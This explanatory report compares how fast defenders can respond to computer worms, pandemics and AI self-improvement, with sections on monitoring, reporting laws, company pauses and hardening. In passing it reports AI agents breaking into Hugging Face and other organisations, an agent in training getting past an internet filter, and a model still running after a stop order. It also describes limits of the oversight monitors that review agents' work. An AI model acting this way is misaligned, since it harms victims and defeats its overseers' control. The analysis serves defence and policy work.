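A few machines act as detectors by running ordinary programs in a special mode that tracks all data from the internet. A program should read this data but not let it take control. If the program is about to run the data as instructions, or let it determine which instruction to run next, the detector stops the program and treats the event as an attack, even if it has never seen that attack before. This tracking slows programs down so much that most machines can't do it all the time.

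The detector then writes an alert that names the vulnerable program, includes the messages that triggered the flaw and describes how an attacker could use them to take control. The detector sends the alert directly to other computers, through a network with no central server.

Each recipient starts a copy of the program named in the alert in an isolated compartment and sends it the same messages, with a harmless test in place of the attacker's instructions. If the test runs, the flaw is real and the recipient's machine has it. If the test doesn't run, the recipient ignores the alert, so a false alert can waste a little time but can't make the recipient block anything. In Costa and colleagues' experiments with three real worms, including Slammer and Code Red, the check took a fraction of a second.

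After a successful check, the recipient studies how the program handled the messages and builds a filter that blocks other messages that could trigger the same flaw. The filter can therefore stop variants of the worm that look different but attack in the same way. The program keeps running and still accepts legitimate messages.

In the simulations, making one machine in 1,000 a detector was enough to keep the infection to roughly 5% of vulnerable machines or less. If a worm like Slammer picks its targets at random and one vulnerable machine in 1,000 is a detector, the worm will infect about 1,000 machines, or 1.3% of 75,000, before it reaches one. The alert then has to reach the other machines before the infection doubles many more times. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, a computer network has enough time to do this.

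Vigilante makes good use of the early alarm that many independent defenders can give. It also removes the long wait for the slowest owners to decide, but only for owners who have installed it. Although one machine in 1,000 is enough to detect the worm, nearly all the vulnerable machines must be able to receive the alert and build a filter. Vigilante would also be too slow against the half-second flash worm that Staniford and colleagues simulated, because most machines could not receive, check and act on an alert in that time.

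### Worms that vary their attack

Vigilante works best when every copy of a worm uses the same flaw in the same program. The AI worm from the Toronto laboratory chose among many weaknesses, including reused passwords. When an intruder logs in with a stolen password, the program works as its designers intended, so there is no faulty behaviour for a Vigilante detector to detect or for a recipient to reproduce.

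Even when each attack does use a software flaw, one alert achieves less against a worm that has many attacks. If a worm chooses at random among ten equally effective attacks, a filter against one of them blocks a tenth of its attempts. A worm that normally doubles every 1.6 days would then double every 1.8. Defenders would have to detect and filter most of the ten attacks to slow it much, and the worm might meanwhile find an eleventh. The alerts could also help the worm, as public security warnings helped the Toronto one, because each contains the messages that trigger a flaw, and the worm could use these against any machine that had not built the filter.

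Recipients can still check some other kinds of evidence without trusting the sender. If one company finds a list of stolen passwords, another can test whether its own accounts are on it. Hugging Face did something similar on 20 July, when OpenAI showed it the credentials found among the agents' files. Hugging Face could see that the credentials were its own and that it had already replaced two of them. A check like this shows a company which accounts to lock, but only after someone has found the intruder's files.

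Much of the defensive work of 2026 focuses instead on how an intruder behaves. Hugging Face's system detects combinations of suspicious events, whichever flaw the intruder used to get in. OpenAI plans to monitor its models' written reasoning. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe, but it had switched them off for the tests. A developer can't monitor the reasoning of an open-weight model that someone else is running.

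An intruder's behaviour is harder to prove to others than a software flaw. A company can report that an intruder read 500 files in a minute, but another company can't replay that to confirm it. It has to trust the report or search its own records for similar activity. That search may take hours or days, which would be too slow against the Slammer worm but could be fast enough against an AI worm that takes days to double.

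Automatic isolation can also give people more time to find the machines it misses. In the Toronto experiment, each infected machine infected another about every 2.3 days. If software isolates 90% of infected machines almost immediately, R stays below 1 as long as people find the other 10% within 23 days on average. If the software catches only half, people have 4.6 days on average to find the rest. An average of 11 days, the same as Mandiant's median for noticing an intruder, would be fast enough in the first case but not in the second. Against Slammer, even software that caught 90% would leave people only about two minutes to find the rest.

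## AI systems that speed up their own improvement

Viruses and worms grow by spreading to new people and machines. An AI system that does AI research could become more capable without spreading, and each improvement could help it make the next one sooner.

### How the loop works

Developers make AI models more capable mainly by training them with more computing power (compute) or by finding better algorithms and data, which produce a better model from the same compute. Finding better algorithms mostly means writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and AI systems now help with all three. A better model does more of this work, which leads to a still better model. Many people call this recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that some writers use the term for any such feedback and others only for research that needs no people.

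An epidemic's doubling time eventually lengthens, but the doubling time of self-improving AI may shrink. This growth may also happen inside one company, without the sick patients or crashed servers that would alert outsiders. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, argue that self-improvement through software alone would probably concentrate power in one country or company. Self-improvement that also involved designing and manufacturing chips would spread power across many countries and industries. Outsiders would notice it more easily, because chip factories take years to build and are hard to hide.

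When each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, the same response delay allows more growth the later it begins. Suppose, as an invented example, that capability on some agreed measure first doubles in 4 months, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. If defenders start responding at the outset and take six months, capability doubles about 1.6 times, or roughly triples, before the response takes effect. If they start after the first five doublings, a little over 13 months in, capability doubles about 11 more times during the same six months, growing about 2,000-fold.

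Defenders could easily overestimate how much time they had. After five doublings, the next one takes 1.3 months. Defenders who assumed that doublings would keep taking that long would expect fewer than five in six months, or about 24-fold growth. Taken literally, the example leads to infinitely many doublings within 20 months, so something would have to slow the growth before then.

### When the doubling time shrinks

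In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden published a model of what would happen once AI systems could do all the work of human AI researchers. The outcome depends mainly on r, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research ever done on it doubles. This r is unrelated to the reproduction number R.

In the simplest version of the model, doubling the quality of the software doubles the rate at which AI researchers work. Each doubling also requires more research than the last, because the easy discoveries come first. The research required grows by a factor of 2^(1/r) per doubling, so

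length of next doubling / length of last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the difficulty of making discoveries grows faster than the researchers improve, and progress slows. The table applies this to a six-month delay that begins after five doublings, the first of which took 4 months.

| r | Each doubling takes | Doublings during the delay | Growth during the delay |
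|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% as long as the last | 0.4 | 1.3-fold |
| 1 | As long as the last | 1.5 | 3-fold |
| 1.2 | 89% as long | 3 | 8-fold |
| 1.475 | 80% as long | 11 | 2,000-fold |

Davidson and Houlden thought r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, so their range includes every row of the table. They guessed that the loop had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. These guesses also depend on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They estimated this limit by asking people how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become. Davidson has called the answers especially speculative.

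Shortages of other inputs could stop the doubling time from shrinking. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines two of these shortages, one of which is compute for experiments. A company with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips can think of more ideas than it can test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

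The other problem is time, because training a new model from scratch takes months. Eth and Davidson think developers could get around both problems, for example by improving an existing model instead. If developers could only partly get around the time problem, and each doubling still took at least a month, the six-month delay in the invented example would cover between five and six doublings instead of 11. Growth would be about 50-fold, which is a fortieth of what it would otherwise be but still far too much for most plans.

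Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways progress might speed up and then stall. Some new algorithms may work well only with more training compute, so capability would stop rising if the supply of chips stopped growing. A component that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can double its efficiency only once more, however many AI researchers work on it. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that help pick apples but can reach only the low branches. The agents quickly make the easier improvements, and then people have to make the rest.

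Such a spurt might still be dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, while progress elsewhere remains slow. Breaking into a computer is also easy to check, since the attack either works or fails. An AI system could therefore become much better at hacking without being able to run a company or design a vaccine.

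### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified AI takeoffs by how long AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

In a slow takeoff, governments would have time to create new agencies, negotiate treaties and correct their mistakes, because the takeoff would last much longer than any delay measured so far for outbreaks and software. In a moderate takeoff, defenders would have to rely mostly on existing institutions. They could develop some new defences quickly, as vaccine developers did in 326 days, but an international agreement would probably come too late. In a fast takeoff, nobody would have time to deliberate. As with the Slammer worm, the result would depend on protection that defenders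 had installed in advance and on machines they had already authorised to act.

The invented example is a moderate takeoff because it lasts less than two years, but its sixteenth doubling takes only about four days. A defender who correctly predicted a 20-month takeoff could still be unable to respond to the last part, when most of the growth happens.

### How strong the loop is now

AI systems don't yet do all the research, so Davidson and Houlden's condition doesn't apply directly. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if a company hired nobody and bought no more chips. To answer this, they trace how one improvement in AI contributes to further improvements.

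Doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability, by about 4.5 points. For AI self-improvement to sustain its own acceleration, the better model must raise research productivity enough to double algorithmic efficiency again. In recent years, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled annually, so doubling research effort should double efficiency. The 4.5-point gain must therefore about double research productivity, which means raising it by at least 15% per point.

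Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual productivity gain is 9% for each point a model's score rises. In a survey, Anthropic staff said its Claude models had made them four times as productive. The best Claude model in the calculation scored 16 points higher than the one released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded.

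At 9%, the loop has a strength of 0.56, a little over half the strength of 1 it needs to run away. This strength works much like a pathogen's reproduction number. Each improvement leads to another that is 0.56 times as large, which leads to a third that is 0.56 times as large as the second, and so on. Together they add up to about 2.3 times the original improvement, so the loop can more than double the effect of human research without running away.

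Even 9% may be too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that the model had sped up Anthropic's staff by a factor of about 1.55. With that figure, the same calculation gives less than 3% per point. But both percentages are averages over a period in which the effect was growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. According to Willison, OpenAI's chart of spending on coding agents shows the median researcher's use rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August.

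Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI does. Its index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. In more than 90% of the work, Claude did at least large chunks, but none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

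To build the index, Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records in July and grouped them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, so Anthropic was using its own product to judge how much work that product does.

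The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. People already delay much of the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced.

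The best evidence about speed came in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's pace of progress at close to double its earlier rate. Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in September. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and said that growth in compute did not explain it.

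A near doubling is about what a feedback loop of strength 0.56 could produce without running away. Both numbers are rough, so the match may be a coincidence. METR's lead author on the economics also works with estimates that predate the assessment. METR warned that its measure relies on tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement. It also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It found that people still drove the research with AI's help, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon matter more.

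### What outsiders can see

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI*, calls automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise", though the experts there disagreed about how likely extreme scenarios were. An acceleration could surprise rival companies and governments because most of the evidence of it stays inside the company where it happens.

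Outsiders can still see some evidence of whether AI progress is accelerating. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looks at test scores, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of compute. A sharp upward bend in test scores would be the clearest sign, but outsiders can usually test only released models, and a company may have been using a better one internally for months. A company's revenue can jump because it is taking customers from another company. The price of compute should rise if algorithms improved much faster than the supply of chips grew, but it would also rise if more people wanted to use AI.

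Even with perfect measurements of progress, the warning might come late. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a self-improvement loop can become strong enough to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible. In the model, organisations that share their improvements can pass this threshold together even when none of them would alone. A monitor inside each company could therefore correctly report that the company's own loop was too weak to amplify itself while the industry as a whole was accelerating.

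Companies can make detection easier by publishing what they know. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Anthropic's index is a step in this direction, but the company first published it on 17 September, so outsiders learned on the same day that the share had been under 1% in February and that it was 26% in August.

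Independent reviewers can check a company's claims, though not quickly. In May 2026, when Anthropic's February risk report was about three months old, METR (2026) reviewed its section on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the section's conclusion. The report had relied on a small survey of staff and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

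METR had much better access for its later assessment. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, saw results from unreleased models and interviewed staff. It published its findings on 5 November, 85 days after it began. In the invented example, 85 days is long enough for about two thirds of a doubling at the start and two and a half doublings after the first five.

Other defenders still had to take most of METR's conclusions on trust, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Public warnings about software flaws can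 similarly help attackers. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep the information from its competitors, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much of the secrecy was necessary.

Anthropic has promised to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that their access will be comparable to employees'. OpenAI has pledged to do the same. An evaluator who works inside a company every day could notice a change in weeks rather than months. How much this helps everyone else depends on whether the evaluator may warn the public without the company's permission. There is no record yet of how quickly such evaluators recognise a problem or what happens when they report one.

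They would also have a lot to watch. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August, according to Raj. Software checks each action before the agent takes it, and blocked about one in 47,000. Each week it also flags about 100,000 records of agents' work for further review, and people see about 50 of them. If the software ranks a serious case outside the top 50, probably nobody will read it.

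### When a company has to tell someone

Once a company recognises a problem, the law may require it to tell a government. The three main sets of rules have different deadlines.

| Rules | Applies from | Time allowed for a first report |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
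| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | "Without undue delay" |

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents, which the AI Act leaves vague. Companies that sign it have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of a model), 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

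All these deadlines start when the company knows about the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. They limit how long a company can keep a problem to itself, but not how long it takes to recognise one. For example, OpenAI's staff saw agents using the internet without permission about 55 days before the company linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

None of the rules treats a sudden acceleration in research as an incident. California's list covers harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries or deaths after a model is stolen or escapes control, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A company whose models began to improve ten times as fast would not have to report it under that list unless one of these events also occurred. The largest developers must send California summaries of their assessments of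 catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but in the invented example capability grows nearly sevenfold in the three months after the first five doublings.

After receiving a report, officials must still decide what to do, and their powers are limited. California can fine a company for breaking its law, but the law gives no official the power to halt a training run. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, but this may achieve little if the company has only used the model for its own research. For now, only the managers of the company running the loop can stop it quickly.

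### How long the pauses took

In 2026 managers at two companies did stop some of their work. The public dates give a rough idea of how long they took.

| Company and cause | Problem known | Pause made public | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after its agents broke into Hugging Face | 20 July | 18 August | 29 |
| Anthropic, after its models broke into three organisations during tests | 30 July or earlier | 31 August | 32 or more |
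| OpenAI, after an agent in training got past an internet filter | 20 September | 25 September | 5 |

The companies may have given the orders some time before they announced them. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, while its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said it had suspended outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. The break-ins it disclosed in July dated back to April, so Anthropic took much longer to recognise the problem than to act on it.

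OpenAI's second response looks much quicker. The company first stopped the affected training run and then, according to the Press Trust of India, said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press connected this pause with earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, which would mean the decision to pause took weeks or months rather than five days.

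An order to stop can miss some systems. In July, OpenAI found that one version of its experimental model was still running after such an order. Existing models can also keep doing research while training is paused, unless managers restrict them too. Each pause applied only to the company that ordered it.

Adding METR's 85 days to the 29 days before OpenAI announced its first pause gives a response latency of just under four months. This total is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different companies and different problems. In the invented example, slightly less than one doubling would happen in that time at the start. After the first five doublings, nearly four more would happen in the same amount of time, which is about 14-fold growth. If r were 1.2 instead, fewer than two would happen in that time, even after the first five.

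Nobody yet knows which of these cases is closer to the truth, or whether managers would respond to signs of accelerating progress as quickly as they would to a break-in. Each pause in 2026 followed an incident that had a specific date and, in most cases, a victim. An acceleration may be visible only in measurements that experts can plausibly interpret in several ways, as METR and Anthropic's researchers found in October. To pause, a company would have to give up part of its lead based on such measurements, without knowing whether its competitors had seen the same thing.

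## Measures that reduce the speed defence needs

Defenders may not need to react faster if they can slow the threat or start before it does. The latency budget shows how much each approach helps. With a head start of h days, it becomes

L ≤ h + T₂ × log₂(H/N₀)

Hardening lengthens the doubling time T₂, or pushes R below 1 so the threat dies out and defenders have no deadline. A head start increases h. Governments and companies can also lengthen T₂ at the source, for example by limiting the computing power that developers use to build more capable AI.

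The best approach depends on the threat. If network owners halved the growth rate of a worm like Slammer, infections would take 170 seconds instead of 85 to grow a thousandfold, which is still too little time for people to act. An extra week to install patches before the worm appeared would help far more. For a virus whose cases double every 3 days, halving the growth rate would add a month.

### What halving transmission does

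Suppose a new virus has an R of 2.5 and a generation time of 6 days. By the approximation used earlier, infections double every 2.8 days. If people halve the contacts that transmit the virus, R falls to 1.25 and the doubling time rises to about 17 days. Defenders then have six times as long to respond, because the growth rate depends on how far R is above 1, which falls from 1.5 to 0.25.

| Cut in transmission | R | Time to grow a thousandfold | Coverage threshold |
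|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 28 days | 60% |
| 20% | 2 | 41 days | 50% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 83 days | 33% |
| 50% | 1.25 | 166 days | 20% |
| 60% | 1 | Infections stop growing | None |

Cutting transmission by 20% gives defenders only about two more weeks, while going from a 40% cut to a 50% cut adds nearly three months. A measure that hardly seems worthwhile alone can therefore be very valuable when added to others. With a 50% cut, which brings R down to 1.25, a vaccine that took 100 days would arrive with two months to spare, and clinics vaccinating 1% of people a day would reach the herd immunity threshold in 20 days instead of 60.

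### Cleaner air and respirators

Some measures, such as ventilation, reduce the transmission of airborne diseases without anyone having to identify the pathogen. *Increasing ventilation reduces SARS-CoV-2 airborne transmission in schools* (Buonanno and colleagues, 2022) compared about 10,000 Italian classrooms. Pupils in the 316 rooms with mechanical ventilation had at least a 74% lower risk of infection than pupils in rooms that relied on windows. Gettings and colleagues (2021) found a smaller difference among 169 elementary schools in the US state of Georgia, where Covid-19 rates were 39% lower in schools that had improved their ventilation. Neither study was a randomised trial, and schools that invest in ventilation may be more careful in other ways.

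Ultraviolet light can kill airborne microbes without moving the air. Ordinary germicidal lamps can harm skin and eyes, so installers point them above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength and barely penetrates living tissue, so it can shine on an occupied room, although it produces some ozone. Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested five far-ultraviolet lamps in a room-sized chamber and found that they cut live airborne bacteria by 98.4%. They did not test whether the lamps reduce infections in people.

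Cleaning the air in one place does little to prevent infections elsewhere. During a measles epidemic in the Philadelphia area in 1941, about 13% of susceptible pupils caught the disease in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps, compared with about 54% in classrooms without them. Later trials in other towns found much less benefit, perhaps because the children also mixed outside class, such as on school buses. If filters halve transmission in buildings where half of all infections happen, total transmission falls by only a quarter. In the example above, R would be about 1.9 and defenders would have 47 days instead of 166.

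Respirators protect people wherever they wear them. In a 2021 survey of Californians, those who said they always wore an N95 or KN95 respirator in indoor public places had 83% lower odds of testing positive for Covid-19 than those who wore no mask. People who wear respirators may also avoid crowds, so the true effect could be smaller. A stockpile protects no one until someone recognises the threat and people put the respirators on, but this can take only hours if they already have them at home or at work.

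### Safer code and divided networks

Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry all exploited memory errors, in which a program writes data outside the space set aside for it. Memory-safe programming languages prevent most such errors. Google reported in 2024 that the share of Android's security flaws caused by memory errors had fallen from 76% to 24% in five years. It achieved this mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages, without rewriting most of the old code.

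Developers can also reduce the amount of code an attacker can reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessary exposure in 25 open-source projects. In OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, people who had not logged in could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was switched off by default. OpenSSH's next fix put about 20% of the program's code out of their reach. This protects users even against flaws in that code that nobody has found yet.

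Other measures limit the damage after a break-in. Segmentation divides a network into parts that can't freely connect to one another. If a company splits 10,000 machines into 100 groups of 100 and the barriers hold, a worm that enters one group can infect at most 100 machines, however fast it spreads. In 2017 NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank, according to Halstead and Righetti. It also came close to wiping all the data of the shipping company Maersk, but one server in Ghana survived because a blackout had happened to cut it off from the network.

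Least privilege means giving each account only the access it needs. It helps against worms like the one from the Toronto laboratory, which could spread using stolen passwords. If the passwords on each infected machine let the worm take over five others, R is 5. Removing more than four fifths of that access would bring R below 1, provided the worm had no other way to spread.

### Buterin's case for hardening

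Buterin's d/acc programme is the fullest case for relying on many separate owners to harden their own buildings and computers. *d/acc* covers biological, physical and computer defences, as well as tools that help people judge what is true. In its imagined pandemic of 2042, people have air filters, but ordinary medical facilities can also make a vaccine from open-source instructions within weeks, and thousands of people anonymously share readings from their air testers.

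Buterin contrasts d/acc with three alternatives. Accelerating technology without favouring defence would leave the world open to catastrophe, or to someone who offers protection and then stays in power permanently. Centralised defence would depend on the centre being trustworthy. Trying to hold technology back would sacrifice its benefits and reward whoever cheated.

Hardening suits separate owners, who take a long time to act, because they can do the work years in advance. A school board can spend two years deciding whether to buy air filters, and if it buys them, the filters will still work on the first day of a later pandemic. But if the board decides against them or never decides, no one else is obliged to buy them for the school.

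Cost is one obstacle. If a reusable respirator costs $30, equipping 50 million essential workers costs $1.5 billion. Air filters need electricity and regular replacement. They reduce colds and influenza in ordinary years, which repays some of the cost, but much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for them. To address the same problem in AI, Buterin suggests making owners of equipment legally liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it.

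Adoption is also slow. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 user whose computer WannaCry had compromised. Windows 10 had been on sale for almost two years when WannaCry spread, but Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate that 400 million computers still ran Windows 8 or older.

Hardening also protects only against the kinds of attack its designers planned for. An air filter works on a virus nobody has sequenced, but does little about Ebola, which spreads mainly through bodily fluids. Memory-safe code does not stop an intruder who has the right password. Attackers can study the common defences and choose methods that avoid them, so defenders need several kinds of protection.

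The critique Buterin found most compelling came from people who worry about AI safety. They argued that there won't be enough time to build the defences if AI matches human abilities within three years and far exceeds them three years later. Hardening also doesn't slow an AI system's improvement inside its developer's data centre. Defenders would have to start earlier or slow the developers down.

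### A four-month head start

Defenders can get a head start if an AI developer lets them use a powerful model before anyone else. They can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have a model that can find the same ones.

GovAI asked about a version of this idea in its worm survey. For the first four months, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of carefully vetted vulnerability researchers would have a model without safeguards, while the public could use only a safeguarded version. After that, anyone could download the unrestricted model. The median expert and median superforecaster both thought this would make a worm causing more than $10 billion of damage less likely than if the unrestricted model were open to everyone from the start. But there were few respondents, and they disagreed widely about how much it would help.

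Several respondents doubted that four months was enough, because defenders have so much software to protect. Others thought the eventual release would cancel much of the benefit. Patch times support the first worry. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by its Mythos Preview model. If the patch spreads at the pace Qualys measured in 2024–25, it takes another three months to reach 80% of machines, the share needed to stop a worm with an R of 5. Defenders would therefore have to find the flaw in the first two or three weeks of the four months. For a worm with an R of 10, even a flaw found on the first day would still be open on too many machines when the four months ended.

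Halstead and Righetti are more optimistic about popular software. They think it plausible that 90% of its users install a patch within two weeks to three months, in which case a four-month head start could be enough for many flaws. They expect new AI models to increase the risk of worms mainly during the first few weeks or months after release, while people are still installing patches.

### What defenders did with Claude Mythos

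On 7 April 2026 Anthropic began a real experiment of this kind. It gave early access to its Mythos Preview model to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic said others would soon have models with similar abilities.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes a test in which Claude models tried to turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Claude Mythos succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in two. Anthropic designed and ran the test, and removed some of the browser's other protections.

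The partners found flaws very quickly. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that they found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* says this figure came from only 33 organisations. It also says that just over 9,300 patches had been released by October for the more than 135,000 flaws that the partners and Anthropic had found. One patch can fix several flaws, but most of the flaws were probably still unpatched.

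The record is clearer for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself and for which it publishes running totals (Anthropic, 2026). The November figures include flaws found by several Claude models.

| Open-source flaws | By 22 May | By 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
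| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws reported to them, or about one in eight. The number of reported flaws without a patch had tripled in five months, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. The patches protect only users who have installed them.

In May, Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons for the low patch count. Many reports were recent, Anthropic might have missed some fixes, and maintainers had more reports than they could handle. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that own their code could move faster. Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws it had found while testing Mythos, and business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

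Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's claims and that almost none of the flaws had been patched. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of individual findings, compared with 629 in Anthropic's running totals. VulnCheck also reports that the maintainers of cURL rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service. Mythos also often rated flaws as more serious than they were. Among the first 27 flaws with official identification numbers, it rated eight as critical, and only one of those kept that rating after independent review.

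Some outside evidence suggests that defenders got more done. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 serious flaws that major organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. But it is hard to tell how many attacks this prevented, since attackers never use most flaws.

Defenders' head start on each flaw is also getting shorter. From January 2027, Anthropic will make serious flaws public 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic made this change because different models increasingly find the same flaws, so an attacker with another model may soon find a flaw even if Anthropic keeps it secret.

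### Slowing AI development

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress and international cooperation, in addition to the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Evaluators can shorten detection delay, but they do not slow research unless companies or governments act on their findings.

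Buterin proposed a more forceful measure in January 2025. If liability rules proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thought a year of urgent work could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. Industrial AI chips could be built to stop working unless three international bodies approved their continued use every week. Each approval would have to cover every company's chips.

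If one body withheld its approval, the chips would stop within about a week, so the deployment delay would be short. But officials would still have to recognise the danger and agree to act. The control would not affect chips made without it, and one body could halt much of the world's AI by mistake.

In the invented example of self-improving AI, a slowdown could give defenders more time to respond. METR's assessment and OpenAI's first pause together suggested a response latency of just under four months. After the first five doublings, capability would grow about 14-fold in that time, or about threefold if all companies did research at half speed. If a 90% cut in computing power made research ten times slower, capability would grow by only about a fifth, though researchers would probably find ways to use the remaining computing power more efficiently.

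All this depends on rivals slowing down too. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead and halves its speed while its closest rival continues at full speed. The rival catches up after a year, when the most advanced AI is six months behind where it would have been. From then on, the rival advances at full speed, so a company acting alone can delay the most advanced AI by no more than its own lead. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause development for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

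Governments may not cooperate either. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Buterin says that safety rules usually exempt the military, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe involving superintelligent AI. He thinks restraint can work for a time, as it has with nuclear weapons, but not forever. A slowdown is therefore most useful if defenders use the time for hardening that will still work after the slowdown ends.

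### Where defenders still need to be fast

These measures could give health agencies enough time to respond to many airborne diseases, but not to the most contagious ones. If the measures halved an R of 10 to 5, infections with a 6-day generation time would still grow a thousandfold in about ten days, and 80% of people would need protection to stop the spread. The measures would give agencies no extra time against a disease that spreads by a route nobody has prepared for.

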